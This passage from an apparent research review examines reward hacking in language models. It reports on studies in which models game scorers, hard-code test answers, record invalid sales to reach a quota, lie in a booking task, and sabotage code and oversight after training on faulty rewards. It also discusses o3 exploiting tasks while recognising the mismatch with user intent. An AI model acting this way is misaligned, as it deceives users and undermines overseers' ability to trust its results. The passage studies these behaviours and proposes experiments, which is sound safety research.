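If exploits depended mainly on how hard a model searches, more reasoning on each task should produce more of them. All six models compared at low and high reasoning effort exploited more tasks at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploits. The two Claude models exploited at least as many tasks with no reasoning as at high effort. These results offer only weak support for the view that optimisation power alone explains exploits.

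Earlier work found carry-over between more similar objectives. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that models trained to win good ratings from users sometimes transferred harmful behaviour to other settings that rewarded it. One model trained to give advice also learned to lie consistently in a booking task. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the problem. Khalifa and colleagues found that learning to cheat on an arithmetic puzzle made their model cheat more on ordinary programming problems.

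Other studies suggest learning an exploit can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues report this for models that learned to exploit harmless tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which covers the kind of reinforcement learning developers use on real models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite the Anthropic study as evidence that faulty rewards can increase sabotage of code and oversight, and deception about tool use. They criticise the tasks in *School of Reward Hacks* as toy-like and unrealistic.

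Sabotage also differs from an exploit because it need not raise any score. If training on one faulty reward makes a model sabotage unrelated work, the training has changed the model's general behaviour without necessarily making it better at finding loopholes. A design returned by a genetic algorithm can't change in this way because it has no behaviour on other tasks.

### Can the system represent the gap?

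When METR asked o3 whether its planned exploit matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. This suggests that o3 could represent the mismatch, but not that this representation affected its behaviour. One way to test for an effect is to change the instructions while keeping the scorer the same.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit available in each setting. The exploit rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In a setting where models could reach a sales quota by recording invalid sales, the rate fell almost to zero. METR's more general instructions, such as a request not to cheat, had made little difference to o3.

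A model can follow an instruction not to hard-code test answers by representing what hard-coding is, without representing what the designer wanted the tests to measure. Obeying a specific ban is therefore limited evidence that a model represents the designer's intent. Stronger evidence would be a general instruction that stopped a model from using loopholes nobody had described to it. This would also be more useful to designers, who can't list exploits they don't know about.

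After reinforcement learning, the models' written reasoning more often included facts relevant to cheating, such as that they could score well without knowing what the task was. The models may have thought about such facts more often or only started writing them down, so this evidence doesn't settle the question either.

### Evolution also produced learners

Evolution seems to be a counterexample to the idea that learned systems differ from older methods because they can carry exploits to new objectives. It is an older method, and it produced animals that learn and people who can plan. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes markets and living things as nested systems in which a slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, trains a faster inner one.

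This example counts against separating gradient descent from evolution, but it supports separating a search from what it produces. Gradient ascent on the dimensions of a bridge returns a bridge, which can't look for loopholes, but an agent able to read scoring scripts could look for them even if an evolutionary search had produced it. The two methods may still differ in how easily they produce such an agent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets a network's weights directly. They think the need to describe a brain compactly in DNA may have favoured general search over long lists of habits.

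### Which disagreements could an experiment settle?

Part of the dispute is about words. If "power" means how improbable a result is under blind sampling, then a model that finds an exploit without any trials counts as very powerful, and no experiment could show otherwise. If it means how many candidates a search can score, the model's success must come from something other than power. Similarly, Demski is willing to call a thermostat a kind of optimiser and Hubinger and colleagues are not, but they don't disagree about how a thermostat works. One reply to Turner also noted that the "target" of reinforcement learning can mean either what the training algorithm increases or what the trained policy pursues.

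The factual disagreement is whether a system's history affects its exploits once its ability is held constant. An experimenter could train one model on tasks with loopholes and a copy of it on the same tasks without them. Once both models solved new, loophole-free tasks equally often, the experimenter would give them unfamiliar tasks with loopholes. The models should exploit these at about the same rate if only power matters, but the one trained with loopholes should exploit more of them if exploits carry over. The comparison would also help separate learned exploits from a general style of reasoning, which Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not do.

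Testing Turner's claim requires a different experiment, in which a model has to choose between completing a task without reward and receiving reward without completing the task. Counting exploits isn't enough, because a model can earn reward through an exploit whether or not it is aiming for reward.
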